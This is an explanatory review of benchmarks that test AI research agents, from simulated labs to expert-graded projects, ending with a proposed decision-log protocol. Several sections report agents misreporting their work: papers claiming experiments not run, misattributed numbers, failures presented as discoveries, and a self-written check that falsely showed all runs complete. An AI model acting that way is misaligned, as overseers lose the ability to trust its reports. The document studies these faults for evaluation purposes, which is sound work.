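GPT-4's designs beat Snyder's only 9% of the time, partly because early models mostly compared places that had adopted a policy with places that hadn't. From January 2026, almost every new model won more often than it lost. GPT-6.2 Astra's designs won 93% of the time, according to *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the benchmark. On the importance of the question, only Claude Fable 5.1 was clearly ahead of Snyder, and no OpenAI model won more than half of its comparisons.

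The result on designs is impressive, but the comparison was somewhat uneven. Snyder wrote many of the papers decades ago, and expectations about research design have risen since then. He also had to use data that existed, whereas a proposal can describe a perfect natural experiment for which the records turn out not to exist.

IdeaTaste seems to show the opposite, since its models came closer to human papers on problems than on approaches. But IdeaTaste gives no credit for a good approach that differs from the published ones, while SnyderBench's graders could prefer a new design on its merits. Most of the models in IdeaTaste were also small or inexpensive. Economists who study politics have a fairly standard set of methods for finding causes, which a model can learn and apply to many questions, whereas the approach in a machine-learning paper is often the new part.

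Hall and Myers found no consistent agreement among the human graders about which questions were better. The models' poor results on questions are therefore hard to interpret, but not meaningless. Suppose each grader prefers Snyder's question in 65% of the comparisons, chosen at random and independently of the other graders. Two graders will then agree 54.5% of the time (0.65² + 0.35²), the rate expected by chance given those preferences. A few hundred comparisons would still be enough to distinguish a model's average win rate of 35% from 50%. That would show that the graders as a group leaned towards Snyder's questions, but an evaluator could learn almost nothing from the verdict on any particular pair.

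Hall and Myers suggest that people may value a research question partly because a human asked it, in which case a model could never win by asking better questions. Their graders weren't told who had written each proposal, so this preference could affect the results only if the graders guessed. They may have guessed correctly, since the reviewers in IdeaTaste identified most of the AI-written proposals. Hall and Myers could test the idea by telling a new group of graders that Snyder wrote the models' proposals.

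## Simulated worlds and replayed laboratory data

Hall and Myers's graders disagreed about which research questions were better, and nobody knew the right answer. An evaluator can avoid this problem by building a simulated world for the agent to investigate. The evaluator then knows the truth, and can measure how much of it the agent's experiments revealed or how good a result they achieved. Two agents can take different routes and both get full marks, without anyone having to decide which experiment should have come first.

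### Scoring an experiment by what it reveals

*BoxingGym* (Gandhi, Li and colleagues, 2025) contains ten small simulated worlds, each a program with hidden quantities. In one, a disease spreads at an unknown rate and the agent decides when to count the infected. In real research, an experiment's expected information gain depends on guessed probabilities. Here the designers set the probabilities themselves, so they can estimate the gain for any experiment the agent picks.

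Suppose the disease infects each healthy person at a rate of either 0.5 or 2 per day, with both equally likely. Testing one person after an hour gives, on average, 0.01 bits of information about the rate, because almost nobody has caught the disease at either rate. Testing after ten days gives 0.003 bits, because almost everybody has caught it. After one day, 39% of people would have the disease at the slow rate and 86% at the fast one, so the same test gives 0.18 bits.

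BoxingGym scores an agent's choice of experiment by its regret, which is the gap between that experiment's expected information gain and the highest expected information gain among 100 random experiments. It also measures how well the agent predicts new results, and how well a second model predicts them after reading only the agent's explanation. The models tested are long out of date, but one result is still useful. Qwen-32B predicted well in some worlds while choosing relatively uninformative experiments, which an evaluator who looked only at predictions would have missed.

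Regret also has a weakness, because it assumes the agent already knows what kind of world it is in. An agent unsure whether everyone eventually catches the disease would have good reason to test after ten days, but BoxingGym would score that as a poor choice.

### Worlds with the wrong physics

An agent that recognises a law can recite it instead of discovering it. To prevent this, Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) built 22 worlds whose laws of motion differ from those of the real world. *SciGame* (2026) presents each scientific law in its original form and in an altered one, so an agent that does well only on the original was probably relying on memory.

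*An AI Scientist Benchmark* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes a similar test built for ARIA, a British government agency that funds research. Its five simulated worlds cover chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships, and each has about five rules that don't hold on Earth. The agent gets three to six simulated instruments and up to 24 hours, then submits a theory. Its score is the number of rules it states exactly. GPT and Gemini models judge the theories, and humans check many of the verdicts.

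GPT-5.5 found all five rules in the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds. The scoring is lenient, because Rowstron and Chadha report only the best of three runs in each world and don't penalise false rules. Some agents in early runs also read the logs of previous attempts, so later runs had to be isolated from one another.

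A second ARIA test, the Alloy Benchmark, scores the material an agent makes instead of a theory. The agent mixes 40 ingredients to make the best material it can, and each experiment after the first 15 lowers its score. The instruments are noisy, but the final score is based on the material's true quality, so a lucky reading does not raise it. When the agents could write their own code, Gemini 3.1 found the best materials on average but used about 159 experiments per run, compared with about 35 for GPT-5.4.

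### A year of experiments that can't be undone

Most simulated experiments return their results immediately, but *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) makes the agent wait. The agent runs four greenhouse compartments for a simulated year without knowing the crop variety or the building's characteristics. For each crop, it chooses six settings, including temperature, carbon dioxide level and hours of artificial light. A crop takes 180 days, and after planting, the agent can only let it grow or destroy it. At the end of the year, the agent recommends one set of settings. Its score is the average profit per square metre from those settings over two planting dates in each of three years of unseen weather.

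Ding and Feng fixed their sample size, prompts and statistical tests before the main study, which used 48 new sites. They compared three low-cost language models with Bayesian optimisation, a method that fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to pick the next experiment. The table gives scores in euros per square metre.

| Method | Before any experiments | After the year |
|---|---|---|
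| Bayesian optimisation | 29.34 | 33.62 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 28.35 | 29.62 |
| MiMo V2.6 Flash | 26.86 | 28.90 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.36 | 28.02 |
| Standard grower's settings, no experiments | 29.34 | 29.34 |

After a year of experiments, the language models had roughly caught up with a grower who ran no experiments. They could read sensors while the crops grew, but in 94% to 100% of campaigns, depending on the model, they planted nothing new until the first crops had finished. The readings therefore couldn't affect what they planted next.

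In one campaign, DeepSeek grew two crops with its own initial settings and waited for them to finish on day 180. It then tried two policies in other compartments, one with much more light and heat and one with low inputs. The high-light policy lost 15.58 euros per square metre and the low-input policy earned 8.79, while the initial settings had earned 22.45 and 20.49. DeepSeek recommended its initial settings after testing these two very different policies but no small changes to the settings themselves.

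The waiting does not seem to explain the low scores. The Bayesian optimiser, which did plant two compartments in mid-season using the sensor readings, scored no better than when Ding and Feng hid the readings from it. The models' interpretation of their results doesn't explain much either. Letting the optimiser's final step choose the recommendation from the evidence a model had collected improved it by at most 1.67 euros on average, against a gap of 4.0 to 5.6 euros. Most of the gap must come from where the models started and which settings they tried.

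The comparison was also unequal. The optimiser started from the standard grower's settings, which the models never saw, and Ding and Feng had tuned its statistical model on 788 simulated crops from other sites. They had replaced an ordinary Bayesian optimiser without these advantages after it scored 7.30 euros below the standard settings in a pilot. The result shows that good starting knowledge plus a careful local search beats a cheap language model, which is less surprising than the headline claim. DeepSeek ran with its reasoning switched off and GLM with its reasoning capped, so stronger models might do much better.

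### Finding a good design and learning how the system works

An evaluator who doesn't trust a simulator can replay a real experiment. *Autonomous Science Bench* (Wen and Liu, 2026) turns published studies into six campaigns in biology, chemistry and materials science. The agent picks a batch of designs, such as enzyme variants or alloys, and a program returns the measurements that the original laboratory recorded. One campaign instead uses a model trained on the laboratory's data. The agent has a budget of three or four batches. Unlike LabBench, which also uses laboratory records but compares the agent's decisions with the laboratory's, *Autonomous Science Bench* allows an agent to succeed while ignoring what the original scientists did.

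Success requires passing two tests. The discovery test checks whether the agent measured enough good designs. For the learning test, the agent submits a program that predicts which designs will work, and the evaluator uses it to rank designs that the agent could not measure:

ranking score = Σ gᵢ / log₂(i + 1), divided by the same sum for a perfect ranking

Here gᵢ is how far the design in position i exceeds a baseline, or zero if it doesn't. A good design counts more near the top of the list.

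Suppose an agent can test four mixtures of two metals, and the best mixtures are about half and half. One agent tries 50% of the first metal, gets a good result, and then tries 45%, 55% and 60%. It finds four good mixtures but can't tell whether 10% is better than 90%. Another agent tries 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%. It can roughly estimate how quality varies across the whole range, but none of its mixtures is especially good. The first agent did better at discovery and the second at learning. A company that needs one alloy this month would prefer the first agent's results, while a laboratory planning years of work on related alloys might prefer the second's.

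Wen and Liu found the same split when they tried simple strategies on their own campaigns. In the table, a score of 1 is the pass mark.

| Campaign | Strategy | Discovery | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki reaction (joins carbon fragments) | Measure the 192 best conditions, chosen by a program that can see the answers | 2.28 | 0.86 |
| Lead sensor | Order variants by a pattern in the catalogue and ignore the measurements | 1.10 | 0.70 |
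| Magnetic alloys | Spread the tests evenly over the low-iron region | 0.54 | 1.13 |

In the first row, the clearest case, a program that made perfect choices for discovery still failed the learning test because it had collected almost no examples of what doesn't work.

Ten combinations of model and scaffold made 180 attempts in total, 51 of which passed both tests. GPT-6 Astra passed both in 72% of its attempts and Claude Opus 5.5 in 67%. Of the 129 failures, 29 missed only the discovery test, 34 missed only the learning test and 66 missed both. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed the learning test in 11 of its 18 attempts but the discovery test in 5, while GPT-5.6 Luna passed the learning test in 6 and the discovery test in 11.

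In one attempt to improve an enzyme that cuts DNA, Sonnet's ranking was among the best of any model. It also found 195 good variants, more than the 190 required. But many were near-copies of one another, and the 195 came from only 142 families, short of the 175 required, so the attempt failed. Whether selecting so many near-copies was a poor choice depends on what the variants are for. Wen and Liu set the family requirement because collecting near-copies is an easy way to raise the count, and the agent had the requirement in advance.

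### When the agent's own model is wrong

Knowing the truth also lets an evaluator test whether an agent notices that its assumptions are false. *SciResearch-Eval* (Weston, Torres Contreras and Gongora, 2026) gives the agent a simulated plate of unknown material, which it can heat in four experiments of its own design. The agent also gets a simulator for interpreting the results, but in some tasks this simulator leaves out real physics, such as a glued joint inside the plate. For each property of the material, the agent reports a range that it is 95% sure contains the true value. A range that contains the true value scores its own width, measured on a logarithmic scale. If the range misses, the evaluator adds a penalty of 40 times the gap between the range and the true value, on the same scale. Lower scores are better, so the agent does far worse by being confidently wrong than by admitting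 uncertainty with a wide range.

When the simulator left out some of the physics, Claude Fable 5.2's ranges contained the true value 99% of the time, GPT-6 Astra's 94% and Opus 5.5's 62%. In one task, the material conducted heat better as it got hotter, an effect the simulator left out. Opus heated the plate strongly in every experiment and reported a conductivity of 1.2, with a range of 0.80 to 1.75. The true value at room temperature was 0.70. Astra also ran experiments with gentle heating, where the missing effect was small, and reported 0.70 with a range of 0.68 to 0.72.

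Opus's failure would be easy to overlook in a real laboratory, because its simulator fitted the data well and correctly predicted a further measurement. Weston and colleagues had set the true value, so they could see the error and look for its cause. Telling Opus to widen its ranges made no difference. Telling it to find conditions in which the simulator was accurate improved its score 2.5-fold, though its ranges still missed the true value too often. With much more reasoning, its ranges contained the true value 97% of the time.

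### Labels from rules

A designer can also fix the right answers without simulating a world. *Decision-Centric Research* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents RD-Bench, for which a program generated 2,000 descriptions of research projects, 200 for each of ten types of decision, including choosing the next action, deciding whether the evidence is sufficient and deciding whether to stop. The model picks from a short list of options and succeeds if its choice is the correct one under the designers' rule. No experiment takes place, so the choice has no consequences.

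Zeng and colleagues trained a small model on other cases from the benchmark, and it agreed with the rules 89.4% of the time. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which had no such training, agreed 36.4% of the time, compared with about 30% for guessing. When choosing the next action from four options, the trained model agreed 72% of the time and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash agreed 34% of the time.

DeepSeek may be bad at research decisions, or the rules may be a poor guide to good ones. A check by Zeng and colleagues supports the second explanation. They asked a separate model to answer 60 cases from an earlier version, which had three types of decision, without seeing the labels. Its answers matched the labels 25% of the time, compared with 23% for random choice. The sample is small, and the rules may have improved since. But until human researchers agree with the labels much more often than chance, a high score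 on RD-Bench mainly shows that a model has learned the benchmark's rules.

### Experiments nobody can order

The designer of each simulated or replayed laboratory decides which experiments are possible. A SlowLab agent can change six settings but can't test a different fertiliser or build a better sensor. These evaluations therefore can't measure how well an agent invents cheaper or more decisive tests. Gandhi and colleagues list BoxingGym's fixed types of experiment and unlimited resources among its limitations.

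Replayed data are even more restrictive, because the program can return only measurements that somebody has already made. An agent in Wen and Liu's enzyme campaign can't test a promising variant outside the pool of 20,000. It also can't measure the same variant twice, so it can't find out how noisy the measurements are, which the best human researchers in TasteVal did first.

The pool also reflects the original scientists' choices. In the lead-sensor study, a model had helped select the later variants, and counting the changes in each one ranked them well without any experiments. Wen and Liu noticed this and removed those variants, but a less obvious pattern could remain in any replayed dataset. The data are also public, so the answers may have been in a model's training data.

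Success in a simulation may not carry over to a real laboratory. Before the SlowLab study, Ding and Feng compared their greenhouse simulator with records from real greenhouses. Its typical error was 2.6°C for air temperature and 10 percentage points for humidity, both above the limits they had set in advance. The comparison between methods also depends on the simulator's details. When they increased the heat that passes between neighbouring compartments on 16 of the sites, the optimiser's lead over DeepSeek fell from 5.23 to 2.19 euros, and MiMo moved slightly ahead of it.

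### Separating planning from luck at low cost

The main argument for simulated worlds is that an evaluator can repeat an experiment enough times to average out luck. In the earlier bird-identification example, averaging ten continuations of each direction at a single decision fork took 480 GPU-hours, whereas Ding and Feng ran 480 simulated year-long campaigns for $18.70 in model fees. They could also copy a campaign after the first planting and let only one copy read the sensors, which is impossible in a real greenhouse. The two copies had the same site, weather and initial crops, so none of these could explain a difference between them.

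Evaluators can separate planning from luck without a simulation. Foster and colleagues did it with 200 real training runs of 24 hours each, since a machine-learning experiment is a program that anyone can rerun. But few evaluators have the resources to do that for every model they want to test, and in biology or agriculture it would take years.

Nobody has yet shown that the agents that plan best in these worlds also plan best in a physical laboratory. Wen and Liu intend to connect their benchmark to a physical laboratory, and propose allocating laboratory time to agents based on their replay results. This would save time if replay results predict laboratory performance. If they don't, an agent that is bad at replays but good at real experiments would get too few measurements to show it, so low-ranked agents should get some laboratory time too.

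## Experts grading whole open-ended projects

Wen and Liu's agents could test only designs that a laboratory had already measured. For an open research question, the measurements don't exist yet and nobody knows the answer. An evaluator can still let an agent work on the question for days and then ask an expert whether the finished project answers it. The expert can accept any route to a well-supported answer and sees each experiment in context. An experiment that looked pointless when the agent ran it may be the control that makes a later result convincing.

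Conference reviewers could grade open-ended projects, but their verdicts depend heavily on luck. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues note that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. Kirgis and colleagues instead chose reviewers who had just spent months on the same question.

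### Shadow evaluations

In a shadow evaluation, an agent tackles the main question of an unpublished paper, and the paper's authors grade the result. Because the paper is unpublished, the agent can't find the answer online or remember it from training. Kirgis and colleagues (August 2026) ran two of these evaluations using papers submitted to NeurIPS. The "Personas" paper was about the characters a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The "TabPFN" paper was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it was given before.

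The authors wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, and helped set budgets large enough to answer them. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 in an open-source scaffold called OpenClaw. They had five days at first, but when both agents submitted drafts that their own reviews rated as weak, Kirgis and colleagues gave them a sixth.

The authors gave the Personas agent's paper a 2 (reject) and the TabPFN agent's a 1 (strong reject) on a scale from 1 to 6. Neither agent made substantial progress on its question, but engineering wasn't the problem. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty GPU environments and ran hundreds of experiments, although nine of 11 collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, and they found a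 few minor results interesting.

### Giving up too early

The Personas agent planned to spend about 42 hours exploring three methods. It got some encouraging results from the first, ignored the other two and stopped exploring after five hours. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, with about 110 hours left. It had tested them on datasets with artificial shifts rather than natural ones. It then wrote a paper arguing that no detector of the intended kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed it, called the argument a "'proof by example' fallacy".

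A negative result can be valuable, as when a team rules out its splitting code as the cause of a problem, but only if the experiment would probably have detected the effect had it existed. Six quick failures on artificial data are weak evidence against a seventh approach. Both agents started with their most ambitious idea and tested each idea too weakly. An agent that works this way will tend to end up with its least ambitious idea because it will have already discarded the others.

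A separate copy of the model reviewed each of the agents' drafts, seeing only the paper, and never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections that the authors later raised, such as that the Personas agent had hand-picked the traits it studied. The agents ran some further experiments in response, but mostly narrowed their claims and added caveats. Neither agent spent half of its $3,000 in model credit. One declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer had rejected the paper again.

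To test whether OpenClaw had caused the problems, Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, a scaffold from the model's developer. Sol had the opposite budgeting problem. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying different hypotheses, and had little left to test the best one properly. It did find a dataset with a natural shift, which the first agent had relied on only at the end, but it also produced an underpowered negative result.

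Kirgis and their coauthors disagree about whether the agents' underlying weakness is a lack of creativity or an inability to let go of an early conclusion. An evaluator could test the second explanation by giving the question to a fresh agent with no knowledge of the failed attempts. The original agents could have given the question to fresh copies of themselves, but rarely did.

### How much weight two rejections can bear

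An agent that succeeded on half of all such projects would still fail two in a row a quarter of the time. The logs are better evidence than the grades because the same mistakes appear at many points in each run. But the logs come from an older model, and on TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 is nearly three times as compute-efficient as Opus 4.8.

The authors knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. Someone who knows a question has an answer may judge an agent too harshly for backing away from it early. Attachment to their own methods probably doesn't explain the rejections, since they liked the agents' initial ideas and the AI reviewer made similar criticisms without seeing the original papers. A stronger test would mix in papers on the same question by other human researchers and hide who wrote what, but those researchers would also need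 months.

Some of the conditions also put the agents at a disadvantage. A software fault wiped the TabPFN agent's working context 14 times and the Personas agent's five times, although the two agents failed in similar ways. The instructions required a paper and gave no option to report that the project had failed, which may have encouraged the TabPFN agent to present its failure as a discovery. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively. They brought in coauthors with other views and published the expert reviews.

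Grading takes each expert days, so the shadow evaluation covered only two papers. But tests that are quicker to grade leave out the decisions that agents got wrong in it. TasteVal gives the agent a metric, SlowLab gives it a list of settings, and REE, where agents beat most of the expert solutions, gives it a working program to improve. In a shadow evaluation, the agent has to decide for itself, over several days, what evidence would answer the question.

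### Conditions that any good answer must meet

Experts can also set the grading criteria in advance and let someone else do the grading. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) worked with ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories. The scientists proposed 15 unpublished follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions each one had to meet. About half of the projects have no single metric to improve. One is to find out how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output is wrong.

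A necessary condition is something every acceptable answer must have, however the agent reached it. The three researchers with the failed training run disagree about which test to run first, but they could still agree on what a report that blames the data must contain. It must show that the loss stays down when the run skips the suspect batches and jumps again when a restarted run includes them. Every number must come from a logged run. A researcher who tested the splitting code first can meet these conditions as well as one who tested the data first. The conditions don't depend on anyone's guesses about the cause or fears about mistakes.

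No one has tested whether experts agree on such lists. In *Into the Unknown*, the scientist who proposed a project also set its conditions, and the researchers in TASTE often disagreed even about which of two proposals was better. An evaluator could ask a second specialist to mark each condition as essential or optional. A condition can also reflect one specialist's preferred approach, if it requires a method that other specialists would replace.

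Lee and colleagues had Claude Opus 5 turn the scientists' answers into detailed rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The agents could read all the conditions before they started and had no time limit. The evaluators relaunched them up to five times if their work was unfinished. GPT-6 Astra then marked every paper, along with its code and logs, four times, and an item counted as passed only if at least three of the four markings agreed.

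Nine agents wrote 135 papers, and none met every condition. The table gives results for five of the agents. The integrity items cover whether the paper reports the work honestly, and the project items cover the required files and the scientist's criteria for success.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Project items passed | Papers passing every integrity item |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 of 15 |
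| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 of 15 |

An agent can pass most rubric items and still get a zero here. If a rubric had 40 independent items and an agent had an 84% chance of passing each, it would pass all 40 about once in a thousand attempts. The most common fault, found in 128 papers, was a missing or inadequate file or record, such as a dated plan written before the experiments. Fewer papers, 83, missed one of the scientist's scientific targets.

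There is also no human result for comparison, so nobody knows whether a good scientist could meet every condition with the same resources. Some targets may be impossible. For example, one project requires a way of choosing measurements that beats two existing methods, and if no better way exists, a paper that reports its results honestly will miss that target. The differences between agents are more informative than the zero, because every agent faced the same conditions.

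Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 runs. In 34 of them, the agent recognised that it had missed a requirement, then reported the shortfall or settled for a weaker solution instead of trying to fix it, much as Opus 4.8 had done in the shadow evaluations. In 58 runs, it accepted the results of its own checks too easily. Claude Fable 5, for example, planned to test four versions of a method at two sizes but scheduled them at only one. It then wrote a program to check for missing runs against the same faulty schedule, so the program reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although four planned runs had never taken place.

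### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

Of the 135 papers, 114 failed at least one integrity item. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the records in 85, and claims of work that had not been done in 68.

Most of the bad numbers seem to be real results that the agent misattributed. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four fifths of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. For example, if the bird-identification agent reported that wider cropping reached 80% accuracy, when the 80% came from a run with a larger network, a reader would draw the wrong conclusion about cropping.

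A program that only checks whether a number appears somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of the misattributed numbers in the labelled sample. Alfaqeeh and colleagues therefore built a checker that also compares the words around a number with the description of the run it might have come from. Of 85 numbers that the checker certified, human annotators could trace 78 to the right source. But it certified only about a quarter of the numbers it examined, and the annotators could trace most of the rest too. An evaluator can use the checker to reduce the number of claims people have to check, but an uncertified number isn't necessarily false.

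The count of 114 failures depends partly on which model grades the papers. GPT-6 Astra graded its own papers and ranked first, so its grades may have been biased. Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a model from another developer regrade 30 of the papers. It ranked the developers' groups of models in the same order but passed twice as many papers. Even if the number of passes doubled across the whole benchmark, more than two thirds of the papers would still fail.

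Papers written by humans might also do badly under a rule that allows no errors. Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite a study in which researchers recalculated the statistics in psychology papers and found at least one inconsistency in about half of them. Lee and colleagues would need to grade some published papers, with their code and logs, on the same rubric to show how far the agents fall below ordinary practice.

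A paper can also mislead when its numbers are accurate. *OmniScientist* (2026) describes an AI research system that automatically checks its drafts. In 36 runs, two thirds of the rejections were for how the agent selected results. Typically, it had run many analyses and presented one that was not statistically significant as a finding. Only one rejection was for a number without a proper source. These figures come from the developers' own system and depend on which faults their checks can catch.

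### Reviewers with access to the code

A reviewer who sees only the paper can't detect most of these faults. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ResearchArena, in which three agents chose their own questions within 13 areas of computer science and wrote 117 papers. An AI reviewer scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the text alone. The three agents then reviewed all the papers with access to the code and logs, and the researchers audited every paper themselves.

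| Agent | Score from the paper alone | Score with code and logs | Papers that don't match the files | Papers with too little evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 26% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 41% |
| Kimi Code (K2.5) | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 82% |

The AI reviewer, reading only the text, scored Claude Code's papers about the same as the average human submission to ICLR, another leading conference. That comparison means little, because the reviewer barely distinguished ICLR's accepted papers from its rejected ones, giving them average scores of 5.59 and 5.34. Human reviewers had given them 6.54 and 5.02.

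All three agents scored lower when reviewers could open the files. Different models produced the two sets of scores, so some of the drop may reflect stricter reviewers. Separating the causes would require the same reviewers to score each paper with and without the files. The change in Claude Code's lead over Codex is more informative. That lead shrank from 0.52 points to 0.09, which fits the audit's finding that Codex's papers nearly always matched its files.

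Codex reported its work more honestly than Claude Code, but its work was less ambitious. It often described its work as a pilot study, and its papers more often had too little evidence, such as a single small dataset. An evaluator who graded only honesty would rank Codex well ahead and overlook this weakness. The agents are several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but evaluators still need to check both whether a paper is honest and whether it has enough evidence.

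### Claims that the original study did not make

*Into the Unknown*'s conditions apply to one project at a time, and an expert has to write each set. *TruthInsightBench* (2026) instead applies the same 29 criteria to any claim an agent makes from data. The benchmark has 40 tasks based on published studies. The agent gets the data and a neutral goal, without the study's conclusions or its method of analysis. A model judge scores how well the agent has supported each of its claims, and the task score is

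score = 0.6 S₁ + 0.2 S₂ + bonuses − penalties

Here S₁ is the quality of the best-supported claim, out of 100, and S₂ is the quality of the next-best distinct claim. An agent can earn up to 10 bonus points for further well-supported claims and another 10 for agreement with the original study. An agent that finds a real pattern the original researchers missed can therefore score up to 90 without reproducing any of their findings. IdeaTaste would have given no credit for an original idea of that kind.

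Four scaffolds running the same model scored between 58.4 and 60.3, too close to rank. They earned 78% to 81% of the points for evidence that a reader can trace from data to conclusion, but only 11% to 16% of the points for controls and 9% to 14% for robustness. A control is an experiment or analysis that the agent could have chosen to run, so grading controls gives some information about its choices without requiring a particular order of experiments. The model was DeepSeek-V4-Flash with reasoning switched off, so stronger agents may score higher on controls and robustness.

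### Work that Epoch AI does itself

Graders can also judge whether they would accept a piece of work from a colleague. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch AI's own work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics, and marked the results by the standards Epoch sets for its staff. The test had 11 tasks, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The best two models met 65% of the criteria on average.

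One error shows why the graders needed to know the subject. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The code had worked and the numbers were real, so tracing each number to its source would not have revealed the error.

Newer models did no better on the strictest measure. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of general capability. On the research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempts, so some of the weaknesses found in the shadow evaluations have persisted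 since Opus 4.8. The models also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason to keep people involved in the grading.

The standard is Epoch's own, so another organisation might accept work that Epoch would send back. Epoch also removes tasks once a model can do them. It dropped a basic chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that work. The remaining tasks are the ones models still fail, so a low pass rate on them understates how much of Epoch's work a model can do.

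## What a standard protocol would have to fix, record and measure

Because Epoch AI sets its own tasks and standard, nobody can compare its 82% for Claude Fable 5.2 with a score from another evaluation. Most results so far have the same problem. Evaluators gave their agents anywhere from a few hours to six days, some hid the metric that others supplied, and few recorded the alternatives an agent had considered. A standard protocol would settle these matters in advance, so that two laboratories testing the same agent could compare their results.

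### Proposals and voluntary habits

Evaluators of research agents have proposed several protocols but have not agreed on one, and their good practices vary from team to team. Ding and colleagues conclude that reporting standards for AI systems have become more specific, but that developers follow them voluntarily and unevenly, and that hardly anyone audits the results.

To see what developers disclose, they read the papers behind 24 systems that automate part of research. The developers of 20 systems had released their code and 17 had released their prompts, but only nine had released random seeds or execution traces. Sixteen explained how they had selected the results they reported, and nine described any check that the system's ideas were new. An outsider who has the code can run the system again, but without a seed or a trace can't reconstruct the run behind a published claim. (The counts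 for selection and novelty are rough. A second reader, working from abstracts, agreed with the first on only 60% of a sample.)

Ding and colleagues turned these items into a checklist for reviewers and added three more. Developers should say where their baselines came from and how much they were tuned, use a judge that did not produce the work, and record timestamped hypotheses before testing them.

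Governments and the public also depend on what companies choose to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that evidence on automated AI research comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases and that existing benchmarks are not enough to measure or forecast this research.

### Before the run

A protocol has to start by stating the question and what would count as an answer. "Get the training run working again" and "find out whether our earlier experiments are sound" favour different tests, even though they seem like parts of one job. The evaluator can list the conditions any good answer must meet, as the scientists in *Into the Unknown* did, and should accept "the evidence doesn't settle this" as an answer. In the shadow evaluations, the agents had to submit a paper whether or not they had found anything.

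The protocol would also have to fix the scaffold, down to its version number. Li and colleagues ran three models in several scaffolds and found that Kimi-K2.7-Code's average score was 0.055 higher in its own developer's scaffold than in Claude Code, the scaffold used for their main comparison. The order of the three models did not change, so at least in this test, the choice of scaffold affected the size of the gaps more than the ranking. Prompts are part of the scaffold, and Ding and colleagues cite an experiment in which changing only a prompt's formatting moved scores by up to 76 points.

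Budgets have to cover compute, elapsed time, tokens and money, because an agent that is short of one can often use more of another. An agent with a strict GPU limit but unlimited tokens can spend days reasoning about each experiment. The evaluator should also report how much of each budget the agent leaves unused. Li and colleagues allowed between two and 12 hours per task, but GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped after little more than an hour on average, so a longer limit would probably not have helped them much.

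Access to earlier work includes the agent's own memory as well as papers and the internet. In another experiment, Li and colleagues had each model write down lessons from one task and read them before attempting others. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average score rose by 0.093 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. DeepSeek's lessons were mostly about checking its work and undoing bad changes, and the number of its runs that scored zero fell from 13 of 57 to none. If one agent keeps its notes and another starts without any, the evaluator is therefore comparing the notes as well as the models.

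For human comparisons, the protocol should also state who the people are, how long they have to prepare, which tools they may use, and whether their best or average attempt counts. TasteVal, for example, compares the model's average with the experts' best, which a reader could not guess if told only that "the model matched human experts."

### The decision log

During the run, each important decision should have an entry in two parts. The agent writes the first part, including its prediction, before the experiment, and the software then locks it, as in the robot-navigation system of Zhang and colleagues. The second part records what happened. Here is an entry for the team whose training loss jumped, assuming that a restart alone removes the jump in 30% of the cases where the data didn't cause it.

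| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision | No. 3, at hour 5 of 72 |
| Question | What caused the jump in the loss? |
| Beliefs | Bad data 50%, learning rate 30%, splitting code 20% |
| Options considered | Skip the suspect batches (1 hour); lower the learning rate (8 hours); train a small model with and without splitting (24 hours) |
| Choice and reason | Skip the batches, because this is the shortest test and covers the likeliest cause |
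| Prediction | 65% that the loss stays down |
| Stopping rule | Stop if the loss jumps again, or 500 steps after the point of the old jump; repeat once if the job crashes |
| What would change the plan | If the loss jumps again, drop the data explanation and test the learning rate |
| **Locked before the test; the rest follows it** | |
| Result | The loss jumped again, 40 steps after the old point |
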